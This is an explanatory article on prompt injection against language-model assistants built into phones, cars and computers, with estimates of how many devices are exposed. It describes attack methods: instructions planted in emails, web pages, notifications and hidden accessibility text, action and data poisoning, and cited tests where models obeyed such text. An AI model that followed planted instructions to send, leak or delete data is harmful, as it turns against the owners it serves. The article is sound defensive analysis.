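# Language models built into cars, phones and operating systems: how exposure to prompt injection grows

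## What is prompt injection, and what is an attack surface?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker places instructions in text, sound or images that the model processes, to get the model to follow them even though they did not come from its user or developer. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or an ordinary software bug, and a sentence in an email can be enough if the program that reads the email can also send email.

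Older voice assistants matched speech to a fixed list of commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. Phone makers, carmakers and operating-system vendors are now replacing these assistants with language models that can read the owner's messages, files and screen and can act in other software. A built-in assistant comes with the device or operating system and has more access than an ordinary app, and much of what it reads comes from strangers.

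### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. It predicts a likely next token from those so far, adds it to the end and repeats. When someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, the software around the model assembles the starting sequence of tokens. It includes the system prompt, which is the developer's instructions on what the assistant is for and what it must not do. It then adds the user's request and whatever the task requires, in this case the emails.

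In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client on Phi-3-medium, a small model. They instructed the model to summarize some emails and not to act on any request inside them. One email came from a man called Daniel, who was planning a team event and wanted a reply with the subject line "Confirm". The model called the send function and confirmed anyway. Daniel's request was harmless and meant for a human reader, but an attacker could exploit the same fault by sending an email that asks for a copy of the inbox.

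Developers tag each stretch of the sequence as system prompt, user text or tool output, which is text that came back from an app or a web page. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed ranking these sources so that a model would defer to the more privileged one when two conflict. The paper argued that models had until then executed every instruction as if in kernel mode, the mode in which an operating system runs its own core with full powers. Labels help, but the model has only learned to give them weight, and nothing outside the model enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

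How much weight the labels carry is something one can measure. Zverev and colleagues take a task *s*, some data *d* and an extra question *x*, and compare the model's output when *x* sits among the data with its output when *x* sits among the instructions:

separation = average of D( g(*s*, *x* + *d*), g(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

Here g is the model and D is a distance between two distributions of outputs. A score of zero means that the position of the question made no difference, so the model did not separate instructions from data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers count words that show the model answered a question placed in the data. In one case the task is to judge the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the data also contain a request for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed the request in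 the data. Across 9,160 cases of this kind, no model reached high separation, and better prompts or further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the measure is still a good way to define the problem.

In a more recent experiment, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. With correct tags, it gave the model's own reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text. So the tag does affect the model's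 internal activity, since the classifier could learn to recognise it, but the style of the writing overrides that effect.

Models do not obey every stray command. In the same paper, an order to upload a secret file, planted in web pages, succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models and 26% on the weakest. Disguising the same order better raised the success rate to between 56 and 70% on every model. We would expect this if models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but did not reliably track who wrote which text.

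### The name, and the comparison with SQL

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of prompts that told GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to abandon the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. A day later, on 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection", and a Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" in the same month, but Willison made the term popular.

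The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a user name. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it and delete a table. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains.

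Willison hoped for something similar, parameterised prompts with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already had two slots, and that injected instructions still worked from the data slot. Four days after his first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

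In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Even if the interface has separate slots for instructions and data, the model receives both as one sequence. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he thinks designers working with language models should try to make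 attacks rarer and less damaging, and should expect some risk to remain.

Others go further and claim a proof. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that if a system decides what counts as a command from the content alone, an attacker who writes content can forge whatever the decision rests on. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point in numbers. Take the model's internal representation of a piece of text and try to tell whether the text came from a trusted source. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability

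½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted representations never overlap and 0 if their distributions are identical. Any overlap leaves some error. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since the word "write" gets the same vector whoever wrote it.

Deeper in the network, where each token's vector has also absorbed its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible, at least for the models they examined. But the theorem concerns only perfect prevention, so we can't use it to work out whether attacks will succeed one time in two or one time in a million. It also doesn't apply to systems that enforce a separation by construction, for example by having an ordinary program outside the model decide which actions may go ahead.

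Models can be built to mark which text is instruction and which is data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the vectors that represent data, so the same word is represented differently in data than in an instruction. Developers can add this design to existing models, and it improved their scores on tests of separating instructions from data. It makes confusion between the two less likely but does not prevent it the way a parameterised query does in a database.

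### Direct, indirect, and jailbreaking

In Goodside's examples, the attacker is the person typing, who overrides the developer's instructions. This is called direct prompt injection. An early target was a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, launched the same week, which replied automatically to any mention of remote work. People soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president, which embarrassed the startup but harmed almost no one else.

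Indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection (XPIA), works through content that a third party wrote and the assistant reads during a task, without the attacker ever touching the device. Untrusted content is anything the assistant reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote, including every message the owner receives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that the person harmed is in many cases the primary user.

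Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They argued that when a model processes text it has retrieved from outside, it is like running a stranger's code. An attacker can put instructions on a web page that a model may later read, or email them to an assistant that reads the inbox. Microsoft's Edge browser had a chat sidebar that could read the open page, and the researchers found that it followed instructions on the page even when the user couldn't see them. Attackers could also hide instructions in images, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The harms the researchers listed include data theft, fraud, false summaries and email worms, in which an assistant reads a poisoned message and sends it on. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat, code-completion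 tools and their own test applications. Attacks on personal assistants that read and send email were still mostly a prediction in February 2023.

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its safety training forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. He complained that people kept confusing the two terms. By his test, recorded in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined together. NIST instead classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. This disagreement hardly matters for phones and cars, where the worry is indirect prompt injection. Confusing the terms still matters, because a developer who thinks prompt injection just means getting a model to produce forbidden content will conclude that it is the model vendor's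 problem.

### Attack surface and exposure

NIST's glossary of security terms defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For an assistant, the attack surface is every point where an attacker can put input into the system, together with everything that input can reach. An attacker's input can arrive through text messages, calendar invitations, web pages, shared documents and photographs, and it may reach the address book, the files and the ability to send messages.

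Exposure is how much successful attack a population of devices can expect, given how many there are, how they are used and how often attacks work. As a first approximation:

successful attacks per day = devices × outside items each assistant reads per day × share of items that carry an attack × attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and researchers usually measure it in tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million phones each have an assistant that reads ten outside items a day, one item in a million carries an attack, and 2% of attacks work. The phones would then face ten attacks a day in total, with one success every five days on average.

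Now suppose an update lets the assistant read incoming photographs as well. The attack surface grows on every phone that installs the update, but exposure stays the same if nobody uses the feature and nobody sends a malicious photograph. Suppose instead that attackers send a hundred times as many malicious messages. Successful attacks rise to twenty a day, but the attack surface is unchanged. A defence that halves the success rate brings this down to ten a day, also without changing the attack surface.

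The formula is crude because its terms are not independent, as attackers send more of what works. Still, it shows why someone can work out the attack surface from a maker's list of features but not the exposure, which also depends on what owners and attackers do.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) describes three capabilities that make data theft easy when one assistant has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Each has a legitimate use, and the theft fails if any one is missing. An assistant that processes no untrusted content never receives the attacker's instructions, and one that cannot send data out may read the owner's private data but cannot pass it on.

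Some of the channels through which an attacker can extract stolen data are easy to overlook. Besides email, they include a request to a website, an image that loads from the attacker's server, and a link for the user to click, since each of these can carry stolen text in its address. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which this kind of attack had worked. He says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. The models could still follow an attacker's instructions afterwards.

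Willison was writing mainly about people who combine tools from different sources and bring the three conditions together without noticing. The maker of a built-in assistant has often already combined them. The assistant's selling point is its access to the owner's messages and files, anyone with the owner's number or email address can send it untrusted content, and sending messages is among the first things people want it to do. Email alone meets all three conditions, because the inbox holds private data alongside strangers' text and the same app sends mail. Willison advises avoiding the combination, but to do that a phone's owner would have to switch off the features that make the assistant worth having. The maker is better placed because it controls the software and can block a route for sending data out on every device it updates.

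The three conditions apply only to data theft. An injected instruction to delete the owner's files, or to send an insulting message to the owner's boss, can work without private data as long as there is untrusted content and a tool that can carry it out.

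## How many devices now have a built-in language model?

Exposure depends first on the number of devices, which is hard to determine because companies publish several counts and press reports often confuse them. A device is *capable* if its hardware can run the assistant, or can run a language model without help from a server. The assistant is *available* if the maker offers it for that device in that country and language. It is *enabled* if the owner has switched it on or the maker has turned it on by default. It is *used* if somebody asks it to do things, though for this companies mostly count people rather than devices.

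The exposure formula needs the number of devices in use, which is the hardest count to find. Most published figures cover devices that could have an assistant, and the number in use must be smaller.

### Phones

In 2024, Google sold its Pixel 9 phones with Gemini as the default assistant, built on its language models of the same name. Owners of older Android phones could still choose Google Assistant, the voice assistant that Gemini was meant to replace. Google planned to retire Assistant on phones in 2025, then postponed this to 2026 (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*).

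In August 2026 Google emailed users to say that it would start removing Assistant on 4 September and continue over several weeks, and that nobody could switch back afterwards, according to Sharma (2026), in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*. On phones that have switched, saying "Hey Google" or holding the power button opens Gemini. The change also applies to watches and earbuds paired with the phone. Li found the switch rolling out widely by 28 September. A day later, dpa-AFX's *Google Assistant Shutdown Expands As Gemini Takes Over On Android* (2026) described users in the United States and Europe whose phones and tablets had lost Assistant, some of whom complained of trouble with navigation, routines and hands-free controls. Google's smart speakers and displays keep Assistant for now.

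Some phones keep Google Assistant because they are too old for Gemini or because Google doesn't offer Gemini in the owner's region. Neither condition excludes many phones. Engadget's *Google Assistant will stick around a bit longer than expected* lists Gemini's minimum requirements as Android 10, which was released in 2019, and 2 GB of memory. Google's *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini*, the 2025 post that announced the change, reported that the Gemini app was available in more than 200 countries and over 40 languages.

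Among Android phones above that minimum, nearly as many now have a language model enabled as have one available. Someone who only ever asked Google Assistant to set a kitchen timer now asks a language model to do it. That adds very little to exposure, since setting a timer involves no text from strangers, but the same person can now ask for a summary of the day's messages without installing or turning on anything.

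Gemini's user figures don't show how many phones have it built in. On 28 October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That figure counts people who opened the app. When Alphabet published the 650 million, 9to5Google noted that it should cover only the standalone app, on Android, iPhones and the web. If Alphabet still counts the same way, the billion includes an iPhone owner who opens Gemini once a month to edit a photo, and leaves out a driver who talks to it only through the car. Photo editing is a realistic example, because in September 2025 Google credited its image model, Nano Banana, with bringing in 23 million new users.

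Exposure depends on how much an assistant reads each day, but Alphabet's results contain no figure for daily use, as Rijo points out. The app grew from over 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025 to 950 million by mid-2026, or roughly 100 million a quarter. It gained about 50 million in the quarter to the end of September, when Google began removing Assistant, so the forced switch had produced no visible surge in users by then. This may be because Google started with less than four weeks of the quarter left, or because many owners had already switched. The slowdown itself is uncertain, since the figures are rounded and two of them are lower bounds.

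Gemini use was growing well before Google removed the choice. Rijo also reports estimates from the audience-measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts to seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not disclose its panel size or a margin of error. Gemini users do not all get the same model. Since 9 October, free accounts in the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models Google used to offer them. This may matter for security, because the weakest model in Ye and colleagues' tests was the most likely to obey a plainly worded planted order.

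Apple's rollout is narrower. Siri AI, the language-model version of Siri, comes with iOS 27. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, written while the software was in testing, gives autumn 2026 as the expected general release. Apple built the models with the technology behind Google's Gemini, so the makers of the two main phone systems now use the same family of models. Their assistants probably share more weaknesses than before, though an attack on one may not work on the other because Apple trains its own versions and surrounds them with its own software.

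Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later. At launch, Apple planned to offer it only in English, and not in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. An iPhone owner in Dublin could therefore have a capable phone and a supported language, Irish English, and still not get the assistant. Among the phones that do get it, MacRumors lists the iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone Air as having a more powerful model that runs on the phone itself. Apple's servers handle some of the work for all supported phones.

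The usual figure for Apple is about 200 million devices. Lautier gives it in *Apple Intelligence*, an article about researchers at the security conference RSAC who had got past the safeguards of Apple's on-device model. He describes it as the number of compatible devices that carry the model, but names no source. The figure includes iPads and Macs as well as iPhones, and it predates iOS 27. It doesn't measure how many people talk to Siri AI. Siri AI was limited by country and language at launch, so it must have been available on fewer iPhones than could run it.

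### Computers

Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to Windows 11 through an update in 2023. Copilot mostly runs on Microsoft's servers, so a computer doesn't need a special chip to use it. Sales of "AI PCs", the most widely quoted statistic about AI on computers, are therefore a poor guide to how many people have Copilot.

Gartner (2024), a market research firm, defines an AI PC as one with a dedicated processor for AI tasks, such as a neural processing unit (NPU). In February 2024 it forecast that makers would ship 54.5 million AI PCs that year, or 22% of all PCs. This count includes PCs whose owners never open an AI feature and omits older PCs without such a processor, even if their owners use Copilot all day. Gartner expected software companies to need time to make use of the new chips. It also did not expect AI to raise spending on PCs beyond the price increases already on the way,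 so many buyers would get the chip simply because they needed a new computer.

Apple's equivalent on the Mac is the same Siri AI as on the iPhone, and it arrives with macOS Golden Gate. Apple planned to offer it on Macs in the EU from the start, unlike on iPhones. Conversations sync, so someone can begin a request on an iPhone and return to it on a Mac. This makes counting devices a little artificial, since one person's assistant, with one history, is present on all of them.

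### Cars

Cars can use Google's software in two ways, and the figures for each need to be kept separate. With Android Auto, the software runs on the driver's phone and uses the car's screen and microphone. With "Google built-in", it runs on the car's own computer, so the driver doesn't need a phone.

Cars with Google built-in began to receive Gemini on 30 April 2026. In *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, Google product manager Agnihotri (2026) announced that Gemini would replace Assistant in existing and new cars, starting with English in the United States. Drivers signed in to a Google account see an offer to upgrade. Gemini can summarise incoming texts, reply to them and turn up the heating.

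Two days earlier, General Motors had published the main number for cars, counting about 4 million vehicles in the United States as eligible for Gemini (GM, 2026). These were Cadillacs, Chevrolets, Buicks and GMCs with Google built-in, from model year 2022 onwards. They would get Gemini over several months by over-the-air update, meaning new software sent to the car over a network.

GM's figure of 4 million counts vehicles that are eligible for Gemini, not vehicles that have it. To get Gemini, an owner must have the car connected to OnStar, GM's network service, sign in to Google's app store, set the assistant to US English and opt in. Some of the 4 million will fail one of these conditions, and some owners will ignore the message on the screen. GM nonetheless said in the headline of its announcement that it was bringing Gemini to millions of vehicles on the road. Within days, Lacsina wrote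 in *Google Gemini is rolling out to millions of vehicles* that it would reach roughly 4 million GM vehicles, which treats every eligible car as one that will get the assistant. GM did not report how many owners had accepted, and at the time of the announcement it could not have known. GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, a bulletin that lists models up to 2027, repeats the 4 million figure and again describes the vehicles as eligible.

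The electric-car maker Polestar began rolling out Gemini in the United States on 30 April, with other regions and languages to follow, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models with Google built-in*.

Android Auto changed later and gave drivers less choice. Google's August email covered Android Auto, watches and headphones, Search Engine Land reported, but cars with Google built-in could keep Assistant after 4 September. Two drivers with the same model of phone may therefore have different assistants in their cars. One plugs the phone into an older car and gets Gemini because the phone has it, while the other has a new Chevrolet with Google built-in and keeps Assistant until she accepts the upgrade.

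Other carmakers use language models from other suppliers. In June 2023 Mercedes-Benz offered ChatGPT to the owners of more than 900,000 cars in the United States in a voluntary trial. Like GM's figure, this counts owners who received an offer, and many of them may have declined. Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its own voice assistant in 2024, and Tesla put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, into its cars in July 2025. BMW chose Amazon's Alexa+ for its new iX3. In early 2025 several Chinese carmakers, including Geely, announced that they would use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

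### What the sales forecasts count

Market research firms publish larger numbers than any carmaker, but their figures are for sales of devices with hardware suitable for running a language model. Gartner (2025) put worldwide sales of "GenAI smartphones" at 260 million in 2024 and forecast 369 million for 2025 and 559 million for 2026. If the forecasts hold and nobody discards a phone, about 1.2 billion of these phones would be in use by the end of 2026.

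Gartner defines a GenAI smartphone as one with an NPU capable of running small language models. It excludes the cheapest class of phone, which it does not expect ever to have such chips. In the same release, Gartner puts the share of "basic GenAI smartphones" with an NPU in 2025 at 41%, though by its own definition the share should be 100%. It presumably meant 41% of all basic phones, but this is not certain.

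Dividing Gartner's spending forecasts by the number of phones gives an average price of about $940 in 2024, $810 in 2025 and $700 in 2026. So most of the expected growth comes from the hardware spreading to cheaper phones, whose owners may never have sought an AI feature.

In February 2024 Gartner predicted 240 million GenAI smartphones for that year, and in September 2025 it put the 2024 figure at 260 million. The two numbers are close, but Gartner changed its definition in between. The earlier definition required a phone to run a generative model locally and gave GPT-4 as an example, although GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers and was too large for any phone. Both numbers also come from Gartner, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast was accurate than agreement with an independent count would be.

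The forecast of 559 million for 2026 may well be too high. In February 2026 Gartner (2026) reported that rising memory prices were making devices more expensive and discouraging people from replacing them. It also reported shortages at the cheap end of the market, where much of the growth was expected. It still expected shipments to grow, but more slowly.

Gartner also has a conflict of interest, because it sells research and advice to the technology companies whose products it forecasts. Its press releases advertise its full reports. IDC and Counterpoint, which also publish shipment forecasts, have similar customers. The numbers may still be right, since a firm that is always wrong will lose clients. But a broad definition of an AI phone lets vendors claim a bigger market and researchers publicize a bigger number, so neither has much reason to narrow it.

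| What | Figure | Date | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | over 1 billion people a month | July–September 2026 | used (people, any device) | Rijo |
| Apple devices with the on-device model | about 200 million, origin unknown | 2026, before iOS 27 | capable | Lautier |
| GM cars offered Gemini | about 4 million, US only | April 2026 | available | GM |
| GenAI smartphones | 260 million sold in 2024; 369 million forecast for 2025; 559 million for 2026 | September 2025 | capable (yearly sales) | Gartner |
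| AI PCs | 54.5 million forecast for 2024 | February 2024 | capable (yearly sales) | Gartner |

These rows can't be added together because they overlap. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in 2025 and has the Gemini app on it belongs in three of them. The table still shows that phones far outnumber cars. If only one in a hundred of Gemini's monthly users let it read their messages, that would be 10 million people, more than twice the number of cars to which GM has offered Gemini.

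### Why updates make the count jump

People keep phones for years and cars for longer, so a feature that comes only with new devices spreads slowly through the installed base, the stock of devices in use. An update can reach much of that stock at once. Ignoring devices that people scrap, the number with the assistant enabled after *t* years is roughly

enabled devices = (existing capable devices × share switched on) + (new devices sold per year × *t*)

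where the second term assumes that every new device comes with the assistant on. Without an update the first term is zero, and the count starts from nothing and climbs with sales.

GM can put Gemini in cars much faster by updating existing ones than by selling new ones. Its 4 million eligible cars go back to model year 2022, so GM took roughly four years to sell them, at about a million a year. If it had put Gemini only in new cars from April 2026, it would have reached 4 million in about 2030 at the same pace. The update could reach that number in several months if every owner accepted it. If only a quarter accepted, to take a hypothetical figure, that would still add Gemini to a million cars, as many as GM sells in a year, in addition to the new ones. Google has sold its in-car system since 2020, and PPC Land's *Gemini is replacing Google Assistant in cars* observes that someone who bought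 such a car six years ago gets Gemini without visiting a dealer.

The jump could be much larger on Android phones because Gemini needs little from the hardware. The main model runs on Google's servers, so a phone with no NPU, which Gartner wouldn't count as a GenAI smartphone, can still have Gemini as its default assistant. Google also made the switch to Gemini compulsory on eligible phones, so nearly all of them have it switched on. Expensive memory chips don't slow this kind of growth. They may even keep more old phones in use, and those phones have the assistant too.

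Apple, by contrast, can use an update to bring Siri AI only to iPhones sold since the 15 Pro came out in late 2023. Owners of older iPhones need a newer phone to get it. The number of iPhones with Siri AI will probably make a smaller jump when iOS 27 arrives, then climb slowly as people buy new phones, with further jumps if Apple adds the EU, China or more languages. The price of memory does matter for that slow climb.

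A smooth curve fitted to past sales would miss most of this, because the timing of a jump depends on decisions inside a few companies. Google postponed the end of Assistant from 2025 to 2026, which delayed the changeover for a large number of phones. A forecast of enabled assistants for the end of 2025 based on Google's original plan would have been badly wrong, even with perfect figures for phone sales.

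Updates can also give an assistant more to read while the number of devices stays the same. When Agnihotri announced Gemini for cars in April, he promised access to a driver's Gmail and calendar in the near future. On 20 October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Personal Intelligence hits the road* that Google was bringing Personal Intelligence to Android Auto and to cars with Google built-in. This feature draws on the user's Google apps to tailor Gemini's answers.

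## How does a built-in assistant let outside text trigger actions?

An iPhone owner might ask Siri AI to find the restaurant her friend Eric messaged her about and add dinner there to her calendar. The assistant may read Eric's message and the restaurant's web page, neither of which she wrote, before changing her calendar. An assistant that carries out a task like this in several steps and chooses its own actions is called an agent.

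### One request, step by step

In the press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) named the parts involved. A system orchestrator coordinates the work. It uses the Spotlight index, which finds the owner's content across apps, and the App Toolbox, which finds app tools that might help with the request. Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk at the company's 2026 developer conference, describes the loop inside such an agent. A request goes roughly like this:

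1. The owner speaks, and the phone turns the sound into text. An outsider could enter here only through sound that the microphone picks up.
2. The software gathers context. This may include messages, notifications, mail, calendar entries, the contents of the screen and whatever the assistant has remembered from earlier conversations. Strangers can get text into nearly all of these.
3. The model receives the request, the context and a list of tools, and produces a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act. Here it might search the messages for "restaurant". Any instructions hidden in the context take effect at this step, because the model chooses both the action and its details. The list of tools is another way in, since app developers write the descriptions.
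4. The operating system executes the tool call, perhaps after a confirmation request, which asks the owner to approve a sensitive action. No new text reaches the model at this step.
5. The result goes back to the model. In this case it is Eric's message, and after a web search it would be a page that anyone might have written. The model then either answers the owner or makes another tool call, and the last two steps repeat.

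A longer task therefore gives outsiders more chances. Apple illustrates this with an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, whose assistant plans tea parties. The assistant reads the owner's calendar and her friends' posts. Apple counts both as untrusted because anyone can send an invitation and someone listed as a friend can post anything. One of the assistant's tools publishes a post and fetches new ones in the same call, so one call can both leak data and bring in a stranger's text.

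*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two frameworks for agents that operate Android phones would follow instructions planted in nine places. These included notifications, overlays in the same app or a different one, a web page's terms and conditions, calendar descriptions, a grocery list and the notes field of a contact called "Mom". The other two were text that an app hides from view but exposes to accessibility software, and a stored guide that one agent consults when it plans. Both frameworks followed some of the planted instructions. Some of these places are easier for an attacker to reach than others. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, but an attacker would normally need some access to the owner's accounts to edit Mom's contact card.

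### App isolation and the confused deputy

Phones normally run each app in a sandbox, with its own storage, and the app needs permission to use shared things such as the contacts or the camera. This limits the damage from a bad app or message. For example, a torch app can't read the messages in a chat app, and a malicious message in the chat app can't affect the photos.

A useful assistant has to cross these boundaries. Siri now needs the mail, photos, messages and calendar that Apple spent years walling off (Sullivan, 2026, *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has warned that agents threaten to break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system (Sacks, 2026, *China's Agentic AI Controversy*). The sandbox still confines the torch app as before, but someone who can get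 the assistant to read their text may no longer need to break out of a sandbox, because the assistant already has access to the data outside it.

This is the confused-deputy problem that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had in mind. The assistant has legitimate permission to send messages, so the operating system can check that permission and find nothing wrong, even when the instruction to send one came from a stranger's email rather than the owner. In ordinary software, engineers can often fix this problem by making the program act with the permissions of whoever made the request. The program must then track who asked for what, which language models don't do reliably.

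Apple distinguishes two kinds of attack. In *action poisoning*, the attacker changes which action the assistant takes. For example, the owner asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a malicious web page with the text of the email in its address. In *data poisoning*, the assistant takes the action the owner wanted but with the attacker's details, so a message meant for the owner's mother goes to the attacker. Data poisoning is probably harder to catch, because an owner who asked to send a message expects to be asked to confirm it and may not check the recipient.

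### Declared functions

Assistants act in other apps in two main ways. One is through declared functions, where an app's developer lists the actions an assistant may take in it. Apple's system for this is App Intents. Apple provides schemas, which are standard descriptions of common actions such as deleting photos, and an action based on one of them becomes a tool for Siri's model. Device owners see these tools as App Actions, which allow requests such as "Send all the photos from today to Eric," according to MacRumors.

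Android's version is AppFunctions, for phones with Android 16 or later. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app declares a function such as "create note", and Android adds it to an index. The assistant looks up the available functions, chooses one and fills in the details. It needs a special permission to do this, which keeps ordinary apps from calling each other's functions at will.

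One of Google's examples is a request to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, reads the results and then calls a function in the shopping app. If Lisa's email also contained an instruction to do something else, the model would read that too. The permission check doesn't protect against this, because the permission is meant for programs like the assistant.

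It is not entirely clear how widely people can use AppFunctions. In February, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) reported that Gemini could already use them for calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several makers. In May, the Gemini integration was still in a private preview with trusted testers, according to Android Developers. Google had probably opened it to chosen partners, such as Samsung, but not yet to developers in general.

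Declared functions limit what an injected instruction can do. If a photo app declares no function for deleting photos, the assistant can't delete any by this route, whatever it reads. The operating system can also assess an action before it happens. Apple attaches information about side effects to every schema, such as whether an action destroys data, and combines it with the current state of the system to decide whether to ask the owner for confirmation. This works because a declared function has a known purpose, but the model still fills in the details, so a harmless function can carry harmful text.

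### Control of the screen

The other method is to operate the app as a person would. The assistant takes a screenshot or reads the accessibility tree, which is a structured description of the screen that Android provides for software such as screen readers. It then decides where to tap or what to type, and the operating system delivers that input to the app.

Google is developing this method alongside AppFunctions because it works with apps whose developers haven't added support for it. McCullough announced a preview on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, limited to selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea. According to a developer blog by utzcoz (2026), the automation runs on a virtual display with its own input devices. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises that Gemini will work only in apps the owner has allowed, ask before making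 purchases and, while it works, show a notification the owner can't dismiss. Google was still building Android's new safeguards against prompt injection when it wrote that document.

Screen control creates more exposure to prompt injection than declared functions do. An assistant that can tap anywhere in an app can do almost anything the owner can do there, including things the developer would never have offered as a function. The operating system receives a tap at a certain position and must determine whether the button there orders a pizza or deletes an account. The assistant also takes in more outside text, because it reads advertisements, reviews and pop-ups along with the part of the screen it needs.

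A built-in assistant may also read text the owner can't see. In one of the tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues, an app displayed harmless text and put a further instruction only in the accessibility tree. An owner watching the screen would not know why the assistant opened the settings.

Makers mix the two methods. Siri AI acts through declared functions, but it can also read the screen and answer questions about it. So text on a web page can reach Siri's model even though the model can't tap on the page.

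### The Doubao phone

The most ambitious attempt at screen control so far is the Nubia M153, a Chinese phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. The phone maker ZTE and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched it on 1 December 2025. It cost 3,499 yuan, or about $495. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* describes it as available only to developers and industry professionals.

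ZTE gave Doubao a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally keep for their own system components. With it, the assistant could tap and swipe in any app without the app's cooperation, and Sacks writes that apps couldn't distinguish its taps from a person's. Some other Chinese phones had already let assistants control the screen through accessibility services. A Chinese research institute's study of six such phones, cited by Sacks, found that some switched the access off after a task, while others left it on after ordering a taxi.

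Within days, WeChat logged out owners of the Nubia, and two other major Chinese apps, Taobao for shopping and Alipay for payments, barred or restricted some of them. Most reports say that WeChat blocked the phone. Caixin Global (2025) says only that WeChat *appeared* to block it, because WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied targeting the phone. In Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, WeChat suggests that users may have triggered its existing security controls. That is plausible, because such controls look for automated behaviour and Doubao's behaviour was automated.

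ByteDance quickly backed down, saying on 6 December that it would stop the phone from claiming rewards that apps intend for human users, according to Tech Edition (2025). Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that the company also restricted the assistant in finance and games.

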